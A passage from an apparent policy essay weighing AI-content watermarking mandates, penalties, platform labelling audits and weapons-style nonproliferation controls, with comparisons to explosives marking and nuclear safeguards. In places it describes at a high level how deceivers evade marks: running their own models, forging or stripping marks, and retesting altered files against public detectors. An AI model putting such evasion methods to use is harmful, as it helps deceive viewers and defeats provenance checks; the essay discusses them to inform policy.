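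Mandates deter nobody only in special cases, such as when nobody ever checks for marks or when an unmarked route is as cheap as the hosted one. Otherwise some actors fall in the band between 1 and 4. Klyman and DiResta consider watermarking worth pursuing because it creates friction for the average user and so probably reduces the volume of manipulative content, but the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, calls mandatory labelling "neither a reasonable nor effective solution". A critic who says mandates are ineffective across the board would need to show that few actors fall in the band or that their deceptions do little damage.

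The calculation counts only the burden on the adversary, so it can't show whether mandates harm viewers or honest users. One alleged harm is false confidence in content marked as genuine, which Ziv (2026) warns of in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* criticised AB 3211, which never became law, because a deceiver could upload synthetic media as authentic and have a platform label it so. It argued that the bill "could actually help bad actors while burdening good actors". Only studies of how viewers react to marks can show how much false confidence they create.

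Forgery could also do harm. Gleichauf and Geer expect states to put effort into marking their own output so that it passes for an enemy's. Klyman and DiResta describe how a propagandist could slightly edit a photograph of a real event so that a detector reports it as AI-generated. Both tricks become more useful as the public trusts marks more, regardless of how much a mandate deters.

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the EU rule will mostly burden people who use AI properly. Anda Bologa, of the think tank CEPA, gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks AI to polish the English. A watermark would show that AI was involved but not who did the thinking, so an employer might draw the wrong conclusion.

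These critics do not all share the security premise. Masnick believes that the threat behind the AI Act "never really materialized", which is hard to reconcile with the view that hostile states are the users who matter most. Bologa accepts that there are good reasons to mark fake recordings of politicians and cloned voices, so her objection applies mainly to text.

Other academic critics want stricter mandates. Nemecek and colleagues fear "symbolic compliance", in which companies announce watermarks that nobody outside can test. *Watermarks Without Verification (2026)* similarly warns of an "empty compliance ritual" unless institutions emerge that can check what vendors promise. Both call for common standards and independent audits. These reforms could make using hosted services riskier for deceivers, which would help wherever weak detection limits the mandate. They would not lift the cap,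 because auditing hosted services does not make it more expensive to run a downloaded model.

### Penalties and the problem of attribution

A defender of mandates can reply that the law could raise the cost of the unmarked route too. An adversary in the EU who uses their own model already risks a fine under the AI Act, and governments could add prison terms or sanctions. The calculation would then add the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If the penalty is worth 100, again an invented figure, a 6% chance would raise the cost of running one's own model from 4 to 10, the same as the hosted route. A 1% chance would raise it only to 5.

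Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws from the US and the EU, most of which never passed, and found that 22 mentioned no penalties. The larger difficulty is that the chance of punishment depends on whether investigators can establish who made the content. A mark on output from a hosted model can identify the provider, whose records may identify the account. A file from an adversary's own model offers no such trail. The mandate therefore helps investigators most with content from hosted models, which a careful adversary already avoids.

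Investigators must also show that the content is synthetic. According to Fábrega and colleagues, no current method identifies AI-generated content with certainty. Even a mark is weak proof against a particular suspect, because most marks can be forged. An attacker who collects enough marked content can learn to put the same mark on something else. A strict penalty would therefore risk punishing the wrong person.

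Intelligence services sometimes identify an operation by other means, such as payments, servers or informants, and a government can then impose sanctions without proving its case in court. But those sanctions punish foreign interference and don't depend on a marking law. Making it an offence not to mark AI content means prosecutors don't have to prove that a video misled anyone, which could help against a suspect within reach. It adds little against officials who never leave their own country, and the AI Act may exempt them anyway.

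The evidence from terrorism is also discouraging about penalties. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found no discernible effect from international agreements. Enders and Sandler found no lasting reduction in attacks on US interests after two American laws of 1984 and the 1986 air raid on Libya. Propagandists may be easier to deter than terrorists. A private contractor with foreign clients and bank accounts has more to lose from sanctions than an intelligence officer. But punishing either one requires finding out who ran the model, and an unmarked file gives investigators very little to start from.

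## The case that incomplete mandates are still worth having

Defenders of marking mandates acknowledge that an intelligence service with its own model can leave out the mark, but they argue that a mandate is still worth having. Its main purpose, in their view, is everyday transparency, and most people who deceive others with synthetic content use whatever tool is easiest. Marks on that output also leave investigators with fewer files to examine by hand. An adversary who avoids the marks by running its own model has to spend money, needs more skill and gets worse output. All these arguments depend on somebody reading the marks, which on social media is mostly up to the platforms.

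### Transparency for ordinary users

Bontcheva and colleagues present the EU's Code of Practice mainly as a response to everyday problems. They start from the growing difficulty of telling synthetic content from human work, and name the resulting risks as misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Their list does not mention foreign states. A mark would help someone who wonders whether the photographs of a holiday flat show a real flat, for example, and the landlord is unlikely to run a private image generator.

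Defenders also explain why watermarking requires a law. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a company that marks its text while its rivals do not risks losing users who fear exposure. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped its watermarking plans in 2024 after a survey found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use the product less if it added a watermark. A rule that binds every large provider removes much of that risk. Liu and colleagues still doubt that regulation alone will bring wide adoption, because ordinary users, like adversaries, can turn to unregulated providers and open models.

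The record since then favours the defenders of mandates. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed hidden watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic has since added one to Claude's text, and says it did so to comply with the AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region, so people in Brazil or Japan also get watermarked text because of a European law. Coverage is still patchy. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio rather than text.

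CEPA reports that users rated watermarked answers as highly as others when Google compared ratings across almost 20 million Gemini responses, although some critics had feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, accepts that quality suffers in very short texts. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, she explained that the drafters discussed the cut-off with major providers before setting it at 200 tokens.

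### Who makes deceptive synthetic content

It is plausible that most deceivers use the easiest tool, but the evidence is indirect. The maker of the Kerch bridge video left Google's mark in place, and the people behind the fake Ukraine videos did little more than cover Sora's logo. For a broader sample, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", along with a few AI-related terms. They examined 500 of the posts by hand and judged 141 to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered. Fourteen of these, about one in ten, still showed the small Gemini sign in the corner, so their makers had used Google's hosted generator and had not bothered to crop the picture.

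That is a minimum for the use of hosted tools, since other hosted generators leave no visible sign. But many of the 141 posts deceived nobody, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not try to identify the makers. None of the other evidence below includes a count of them either, so "most" remains an assumption, and it fits some kinds of deception better than others.

The case for incomplete mandates fits spam and public fraud well. In research on how spammers and scammers build audiences, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 popular Facebook pages that relied heavily on AI images. *AI labels*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, lists a February 2026 report on AI-made videos of fake court verdicts that were flooding YouTube and fooling viewers. People who produce such material in bulk want cheap, quick tools, and a label on the post would reach the people they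 are trying to fool. The case is weaker for phone fraud with cloned voices, because no platform stands between the caller and the victim to read a watermark.

The assumption fits sexual imagery badly. Indicator reported in March 2026 that Meta was still making money from AI "nudifiers", apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The easiest tool for making these images is a specialised service whose operator already sells a product for abuse and has little reason to obey a marking law. Knowing that a picture is fake also doesn't undo the harm to the person in it. A mark could still help the police find the provider.

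A mandate can reach domestic political campaigns most easily, because a party has an address, a reputation and lawyers. Campaigns may still need pushing to disclose their use of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several small audits by the research group AI Forensics, including one of the 2026 French elections, which found most AI-generated posts unlabelled. They also cite an analysis of X posts that other users had corrected, in which about 11% of the corrections mentioned AI but only 1% of the posts' captions did. If posters seldom disclose AI use, a mark that the provider adds automatically is worth more than a rule that relies on the poster.

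### How marks shrink the pile

Suppose a fact-checking team has 1,000 suspect items, of which 600 are synthetic. Software finds a watermark on 500 of the synthetic items, and the team sets those aside. Of the 500 items left to examine, 100 are synthetic, so the synthetic share has fallen from 60% to 20%. If each item takes half an hour to examine, the team has saved 250 hours.

The Code of Practice makes this kind of sorting possible, because it bars signatories from limiting how many requests fact-checkers, police and researchers send to their detectors. Marks can also identify AI content that people cannot. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined by hand, five posts carried a platform's AI label even though the annotators had spent significant time on each and found no clear sign of AI.

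The time saved depends on who made the synthetic items. In the example, five in six came from people who used a marking service and did not remove the mark. If a wartime propaganda campaign had made most of the synthetic items with its own model, software might find marks on only 100 of the 600. The team would still have 900 items to examine, 500 of them synthetic, and would have saved a tenth of its time.

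The 100 unmarked synthetic items in the original example could come from people who stripped a mark, used a service that ignores the law, or ran their own model. Suppose 30 came from a state-backed group with its own model. Those 30 would be 3% of the original pile and 6% of the smaller one, so the team would come across them twice as often, but it could not tell from the sorting which items they were.

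Analysts who remove marked items first also have to be more careful with the tools they use on the rest. A forensic detector that catches 80% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones would flag 480 synthetic items and 40 genuine ones in the original pile, so 92% of its flags would be right. In the smaller pile left after sorting, it would flag 80 synthetic items and the same 40 genuine ones, so only 67% would be right. Sorting by marks first still reduces the total number of mistakes from 160 to 60, but if analysts trusted the detector's flags as much as before, a larger share of their accusations would be wrong.

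### Whether platforms read the marks

A mark on a social media post helps an ordinary viewer only if the platform reads it and displays a label. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users to assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections, public security and fundamental rights. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one optional measure. Nine platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, state in their policies that they look for signed metadata or similar signals, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

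Auditors have tested this by uploading synthetic files and checking which ones were labeled. Indicator ran the first of these tests in October 2025 and described a second in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran theirs on 21 September 2026, checking each post after 24 hours.

| Audit | Uploads | Labelled by the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 posts (33%) |
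| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten generators, in 59 uploads | 36 uploads (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

The rates seem to be rising, though the three tests used different files, and the last one was small and used a single new account per platform. Most of the files in the September test should have been easy to label, because 15 of the 17 carried a machine-readable mark when the auditors uploaded them and nobody had tried to remove it. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, which had signed metadata and a SynthID watermark, although both platforms say they read signed metadata. Every platform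 labelled Gemini's files.

Some of the failures come from companies using different formats. IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta AI uses a field in the ordinary photo metadata to record the use of AI. In March, Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they did not check that field.

A label also has to be where viewers will see it. Instagram and YouTube put some of their AI labels in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. Across all the posts Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible. Instagram labelled 82% of the test uploads, so if the same share of those labels was directly visible, only about half of the uploads would have shown a label to someone scrolling past.

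Platforms labelled real posts less often than test files. The auditors used risk-related keywords to find 400 posts, examined them by hand, and identified 43 as deepfakes by the European Commission's definition. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Platforms had labelled 14 of them (33%). The auditors could not tell whether the other 29 had never carried a mark, had lost it, or carried one that the platform ignored. They counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most skilful fakes. The 33% figure comes from the first weeks of the EU rules, when older generators did not yet have to mark anything.

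Platforms also remove marks, which weakens the triage argument more directly. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts again where the platform allowed it, and found that most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could read. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to content it had labelled. Fact-checkers usually work from copies found on platforms, so the marks may be gone before they receive the file. Of the ten generators tested, only Gemini, OpenAI's tools and Runway embedded SynthID.

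This means the marks would save the fact-checkers less work. If the 500 marked items came equally from those ten generators, and only SynthID survived the upload, software would find marks on 150 of them. The team would have 850 items left to examine, 450 of them synthetic. In practice, software would probably find marks on more than 150, because Google and OpenAI account for a large share of what people generate.

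Even if a watermark survives, it is useful only if a working detector can read it. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with large AI image, video or audio services. Seven did not appear to have one. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the images its own generator had made.

Existing technology could fix most of these faults, since for almost every one at least one platform already does better. But platforms have little commercial incentive to fix them. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk quotes, notes that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated, so a platform that labels thoroughly may lose some of the attention it sells to advertisers. The EU could make up for the weak incentive by requiring platforms to look for marks, as China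 does.

### What defenders can say about the own-model adversary

Even perfect labels would not cover an adversary who runs its own model. Paul Friedl makes this point in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), while finding the Code sensible on several other questions. Friedl thinks the drafters paid too little attention to malicious actors who deliberately evade detection, and considers them more dangerous and harder to stop than people who post harmless synthetic content. Free public detectors for images, audio and video may even help these actors, who can alter a file and retest it until the detector finds nothing. Forensic detection can be the only remedy against systems that never add a mark, but the Code makes it optional.

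Defenders reply that marking mandates were never meant to stop adversaries who run or train their own models. This fairly answers anyone who judges the laws only by their effect on intelligence services. It is less convincing as a description of what supporters have promised, since the Code's drafters list misinformation and manipulation at scale among the problems they want to address. The reply also makes the case for mandates depend almost entirely on everyday benefits, many of which currently rely on platforms that label only some of the content they could.

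The argument that mandates make evasion harder is the only one that directly concerns adversaries who run their own models. An operation that gives up hosted models has to find hardware and people who can run a model. Its output may also be worse, as suggested by the quality problems of CopyCop, a Russian influence network that runs its own language models. The cap in the sceptics' calculation still limits how much a mandate can add, and a mandate adds nothing if the operation already runs its own model for another reason, such as the risk that a provider will close its accounts.

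## The case for controlling models and computing power as weapons materials are controlled

Watermarking mandates do not restrict an adversary's model or computers, and some security specialists would control those instead. Sceptics of mandates argue that the easiest way to produce unmarked content limits what a mandate can achieve. Restricting who can obtain chips and trained models would make producing that content harder, if the restrictions held. Governments have long controlled the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons this way, a policy called nonproliferation. It has worked better for some materials than for others, so the case for extending it to AI depends on which of those materials AI more closely resembles.

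### How governments control weapons materials

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists by how much civilian use they have. The strictest list contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, and a member state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as research on protection. The loosest list contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a raw material for plastics. States must declare every plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of these a year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit the larger plants to check the declarations.

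Chlorine is on none of the lists, because water companies and factories everywhere use it. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but declarations of listed chemicals could not have warned of the attack.

The Australia Group, an informal club of 42 countries and the EU, coordinates its members' export licensing. It was formed in 1985, after UN investigators had confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and governments had realised that Iraq was buying ingredients from ordinary chemical companies. Members agree on a common list of goods, and each writes it into its own law. An exporter of a listed item must apply for a licence and name the buyer and the purpose. Officials may ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use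 the goods and promises not to pass them on, and they may visit the site before or after delivery. These checks on who receives a good and how they use it are called end-user verification. In the EU, the Dual-Use Regulation governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The European Commission (2026) began an overall evaluation of it in June.

Nuclear safeguards work like bookkeeping. The operator's records give the amount of plutonium or enriched uranium that a plant should contain, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare this with what they measure:

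material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg should have 210 kg left. If inspectors find 206 kg, 4 kg are missing, which is half of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The gap is almost certainly real if the measurements have a standard error of 1 kg, but it could easily be noise if the standard error is 3 kg. This check relies on the fact that taking plutonium leaves less of it behind.

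End-user checks failed in the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, used them to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network that spread the work across several countries. A Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge parts for a trading firm in Dubai, and later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. On paper, the order was for metal components from a plausible buyer in a country with no bomb programme. American and British intelligence agencies uncovered the trade, and in October 2003 the two governments had a ship carrying the parts to Libya diverted to Italy.

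Even with the network's help, Libya had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme that December. Machines are slow to buy and hard to assemble, but designs are much easier to pass on. Swiss investigators later found electronic warhead drawings on network members' computers, and nobody could establish who else had copies.

### What happened when states marked plastic explosives

The closest precedent for a marking mandate is a treaty on plastic explosives, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010) lists among nonproliferation regimes. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The bomb contained Semtex, a Czechoslovak plastic explosive that was nearly impossible to detect. Within three months, the International Civil Aviation Organization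 (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had a group of specialists working on the problem, and 39 states signed the convention on 1 March 1991.

Vapour detectors have trouble detecting C-4, the US military's plastic explosive, because its main ingredient gives off almost no vapour. The National Research Council's *Improving the Capability to Detect Explosives* (1998) gives that ingredient's vapour pressure as 1.4 billionths of a torr, compared with about 2 thousandths of a torr for the best marking agent. Adding a little of the agent during manufacture therefore makes C-4 about a million times easier to detect.

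ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) requires member states to prevent unmarked plastic explosives from being made or moved across borders. Members had three years to use up, mark or destroy unmarked stocks in civilian hands, and fifteen years to do the same with loose stocks held by the military and police. Explosives already built into shells, mines and other military devices are exempt, much as the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

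The convention on marking plastic explosives worked well as a rule for factories. According to the National Academies' *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998), only eleven countries could make these explosives when it took effect in June 1998. Horacek, Mostak and Stancl (2001), in *Detection of Plastic Explosives*, report that Czech producers had marked Semtex in full-scale production since 1991. The convention had 156 parties in April 2023, according to ICAO's status list. Marking mandates for AI start from a much worse position, because far more than eleven organisations can build a generative model.

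The National Research Council warned in 1998 that bombers could still stockpile unmarked explosives during the transition, buy them in countries without a marking programme, or improvise them from common chemicals. Security staff therefore could not conclude that a package without a marker was safe, just as a viewer cannot conclude that a war video without SynthID was not made by AI. The council also noted that most bombings in the United States hit places where nobody was looking for explosives, so a marker would have gone unread, as AI marks often do on social media.

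Old stocks were a problem too. *The challenge of detecting explosives*, published in the mid-2000s by the British defence institute RUSI, reported that Libya had received almost 700 tonnes of Semtex in the 1980s, and said most illegal stocks were probably of the old unmarked kind.

Home-made explosives mattered more. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) states that attackers used them in the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU, including London in 2005, Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. It also lists Madrid in 2004, but according to RUSI those bombers used dynamite made for mining. The convention covers neither home-made explosives nor mining dynamite, because its definition is limited to mouldable explosives with particular ingredients.

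Requiring a dozen factories to mark their explosives made one type much easier to find, but did nothing about explosives that came from elsewhere. The history doesn't show that marking drove attackers to home-made bombs. The Irish Republican Army was using home-made mixtures in the 1930s, and fertiliser bombs decades before anybody marked Semtex. The European Commission explains the popularity of home-made explosives by how easy they are to make and how available the ingredients are. The number of bombings in the EU fell from the late 1990s until 2012, as marked explosives replaced unmarked ones, but the Irish and Basque campaigns wound down in the same years, so marking may not explain the drop.

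Switzerland tried another kind of mark, which helps police trace an explosive after the blast. Since 1980 it has required manufacturers to mix tiny coded particles into commercial explosives, which show where and roughly when the explosive was made. The National Research Council's *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) examined 254 Swiss bombings from 1984 to 1994. Police found particles in 63 cases and solved 44% of these, against 16% of the rest. The difference probably overstates what the particles achieved. Police could find them only if the bomber had used a commercial product, and Swiss buyers of commercial explosives had to pass an examination, hold a licence and appear in sales records. Bombers who mixed chemicals at home left no such records.

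According to an earlier US study summarised by the National Research Council, such tags would be quite useful against some bombers but of questionable use against the most sophisticated terrorists. The council added that tags would have little value in a country such as Israel, where the major bombs were home-made or came from hostile states. AI watermarks likewise help investigators more against careless users of hosted models than against an intelligence service that runs its own.

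### From marks to ingredients

The EU turned to precursor control, the tracking or licensing of inputs needed to make a dangerous product. From September 2014, a regulation restricted public access to certain chemicals above set concentrations and required sellers to report suspicious purchases. According to the European Commission, fewer of the restricted products were on sale afterwards, and some member states recorded a significant drop in police cases. In 2015, a shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycling race in Frankfurt.

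But terrorists continued to obtain the chemicals, often legally. Some falsely claimed to be professional users. Others bought online, where sellers checked less, or spread their purchases over time and across several shops. The EU replaced the rules with Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which since 2021 has barred members of the public from restricted chemicals unless their country licenses them. Before issuing a licence, a country must carry out a security screening that includes a criminal record check, as EUbusiness explains. Bombings have continued. eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025* reports that ten attacks in the EU in 2024 involved improvised explosive devices and fifteen involved fire accelerants.

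Precursor control made attacks harder, though not impossible, and produced tips for the police, but only because attackers had to buy some of their materials.

### The AI counterparts and their current status

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a nonproliferation regime for AI. As Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology summarises it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread, developers would lock down the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards in the models would make them less useful for attacks.

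Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim the nonproliferation part of their plan at terrorists, who might use AI to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. For rival great powers, they propose deterrence. The nonproliferation part therefore does not cover a state that runs its own propaganda model, but the plan could still affect smaller groups and contractors.

A government that wanted to stop adversaries from making synthetic media could try to control chips, training runs, finished model weights, or the outputs of stronger models, which other developers can use to train their own models (distillation). Customer checks by cloud companies, location checks on chips, and duties on sites that host models are the counterparts of the end-user certificates and site inspections used for weapons materials.

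| Control on weapons materials | AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for materials | Licence for advanced chips | The US has restricted sales to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider some applications case by case. |
| Declaration of production | Report of a large training run | EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission above a compute threshold. A US reporting duty from 2023 ended in January 2025. |
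| Control of the finished material | Licence for exporting weights | A US rule of January 2025 covered the most capable unpublished weights. The Commerce Department abandoned it that May. |
| Control of by-products | Limits on training with a stronger model's outputs | Mostly a matter of providers' contracts. |
| End-user certificate | Identity checks by cloud companies | The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024, which was still a proposal at the end of 2025. |
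| Site inspection | Location check on exported chips | The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would make it compulsory. |
| Licensed retailer | Duties on sites that host weights | California's rule starts in January 2027. |

Even the abandoned US rule on model weights left out models that anyone could download. The US government has also tried more improvised controls, such as its review of new models in 2026. Lawfare, a site on national security law, criticised that review as arbitrary, with unknown standards and contested legal authority.

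Customer checks matter because a group can rent chips by the hour without owning any. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do, and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Khan's method would defeat simple checks, since a front company in a third country could rent the chips and describe a plausible business. Hostile use would also be hard to tell from ordinary use, because a propagandist who generates videos on a rented machine looks much like an advertising agency.

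A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km and cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. This could expose smuggled chips, but it would not show who uses a chip or for what. Toner doubts that features of this kind would stop terrorists, but finds them promising for verifying agreements between the United States and China.

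Toner told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there was "very little agreement" on the goal of the existing chip export rules. A rule meant to slow a rival's most advanced projects can succeed even if thousands of chips leak, but one meant to keep a propaganda group from generating videos may fail if a single chip does.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chips are well suited to weapons-style controls because they are physical objects that officials can count, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Chip controls could therefore hinder an adversary who wants to train a leading model from scratch, but they do much less against one who downloads or fine-tunes an existing model.

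The nuclear bookkeeping formula cannot reveal that someone has stolen model weights by copying them. Stealing plutonium lowers the measured closing stock, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the amount unaccounted for is zero. A developer therefore has to stop every copy before it leaves the building, and developers of open-weight models have already chosen to give copies away.

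Released model weights also can't be recalled. The explosives convention gave states three or fifteen years to get rid of unmarked stocks, and any that escaped disposal would eventually deteriorate. A downloaded model doesn't deteriorate, so a propagandist can still use it in ten years, though its output may look dated beside that of newer generators.

Rules on chemical precursors have partly solved the problem of civilian use. The EU lets the public buy weak solutions of many chemicals but restricts strong ones. US export rules similarly limit chips by performance. Such a limit makes sense for the enormous clusters that train leading models, but generating content takes far less computing power, and a limit low enough to stop it would cover the graphics cards people buy for video games.

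The most important difference is that precursor controls rely on repeat purchases, which an adversary running their own model hardly needs. Making a bomb uses up its ingredients, so somebody who plans a second attack has to buy more, which gives another seller the chance to notice, as the shop did before the Frankfurt race. A model can be reused. Suppose each purchase has a 10% chance of leading to a report (an invented figure). A group that needs ten purchases has only about a 35% chance of going unreported (0.9 to the tenth power). A group that downloads one model faces the 10% risk once, even if it goes on to make ten thousand videos.

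In these respects, a downloadable model is closer to chlorine than to plutonium. It is too common and useful for a licensing system to keep it from a determined group, but the law can still forbid particular uses of it.

### Permanent control or a head start

Toner makes a more general argument against nonproliferation, based on falling costs. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. Toner therefore separates "frontier targets", which concern only the most advanced systems, from "fixed-capability targets", such as the ability to help a novice build a pathogen. Chip controls can slow a frontier project that needs hundreds of thousands of processors. To stop a fixed capability from spreading, they have to cover more people and smaller machines each year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed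 for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

The effect of a control on a fixed capability is easy to calculate. Let C be the cost when a developer first achieves the capability, B the adversary's budget, and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. The adversary can afford it after

t = log(C / B) / log(r) years.

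With invented figures of $100 million for C, $100,000 for B and a tenfold yearly fall in cost, the wait, t, is 3 years. A control that doubles the adversary's cost adds less than four months. To add a full year, it would have to make the capability ten times as expensive. Once the cost has fallen below the adversary's budget, t is negative and there is no wait left to extend. This is already true of convincing text and still images, because capable models are free to download.

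Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare. Toner accepts limited controls that lengthen this buffer, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues stated the idea earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply and also blocks beneficial uses, and urged governments to work on reducing the harm from capabilities that do spread.

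The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that malicious actors can ignore licensing requirements, and that states can easily afford to train models. They also think nonproliferation makes societies more fragile. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A defence that relies mainly on keeping models scarce also fails all at once if someone leaks the weights.

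The journalist Derek Thompson replied that AI's unforeseen abilities set it apart from earlier technologies and may justify extraordinary government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute. They argue that nuclear controls were enormously costly but at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while AI has no such bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Effective nonproliferation would therefore mean restricting open-weight models and even access to hosted ones, and demands for government control would grow as the technology improves.

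They offer encryption as a precedent. The US government once treated encryption software as an export-controlled munition and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of an algorithm on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled the rules back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Encryption is a better parallel for AI weights than uranium is, because weights and encryption software are both files. It is a weaker parallel for chips, which are physical objects.

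The "few months" also weaken Kapoor and Narayanan's own alternative. They want to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover, but hospitals and local governments can't rebuild their defences in a few months either. They concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and they regard chip export controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. Toner likewise admits that the buffer may be too short.

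The disagreement over nonproliferation is therefore smaller than it appears. Toner observes that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time. The dispute is sharpest with those who want to keep dangerous models from malicious groups indefinitely, a position Toner attributes to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

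Later contributions mostly favour resilience. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls cannot keep up with technology that is "cheap to copy" and recommends AI systems that detect attacks in real time. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* expects AI control to look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than arms control. RAND's Brian Jackson treats resilience as a core part of national strategy in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts consider whether their countries could work together against misuse by private groups. Such an agreement would not restrain either state's own propaganda.

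Most of these authors are thinking of cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which months of delay could save many lives. Delay matters less against propaganda, because the models are already out and no single fake does comparable damage. The alternative to controls also has to be different. Against bioweapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen the steps that come after the AI has given its advice, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Propaganda requires no such order, so defenses have to focus on publication, where the operator still needs accounts, an audience, and viewers who can't tell the fake from a genuine recording.

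## The case for signing genuine recordings, and for detecting what is unmarked

Marking mandates and controls on models try to change what the adversary does, but two other defences do not need the adversary's cooperation. Photographers and publishers can sign their genuine recordings so that viewers can check where a file came from. Analysts can run forensic detectors on files that have neither a signature nor a watermark, although these detectors work much worse when the adversary's model is new to them.

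### How a camera signs a photograph

AI companies attach Content Credentials to synthetic images, and a camera can use the same format to record that a picture came from its sensor. The technical standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the example of somebody taking a photograph. The procedure has six steps:

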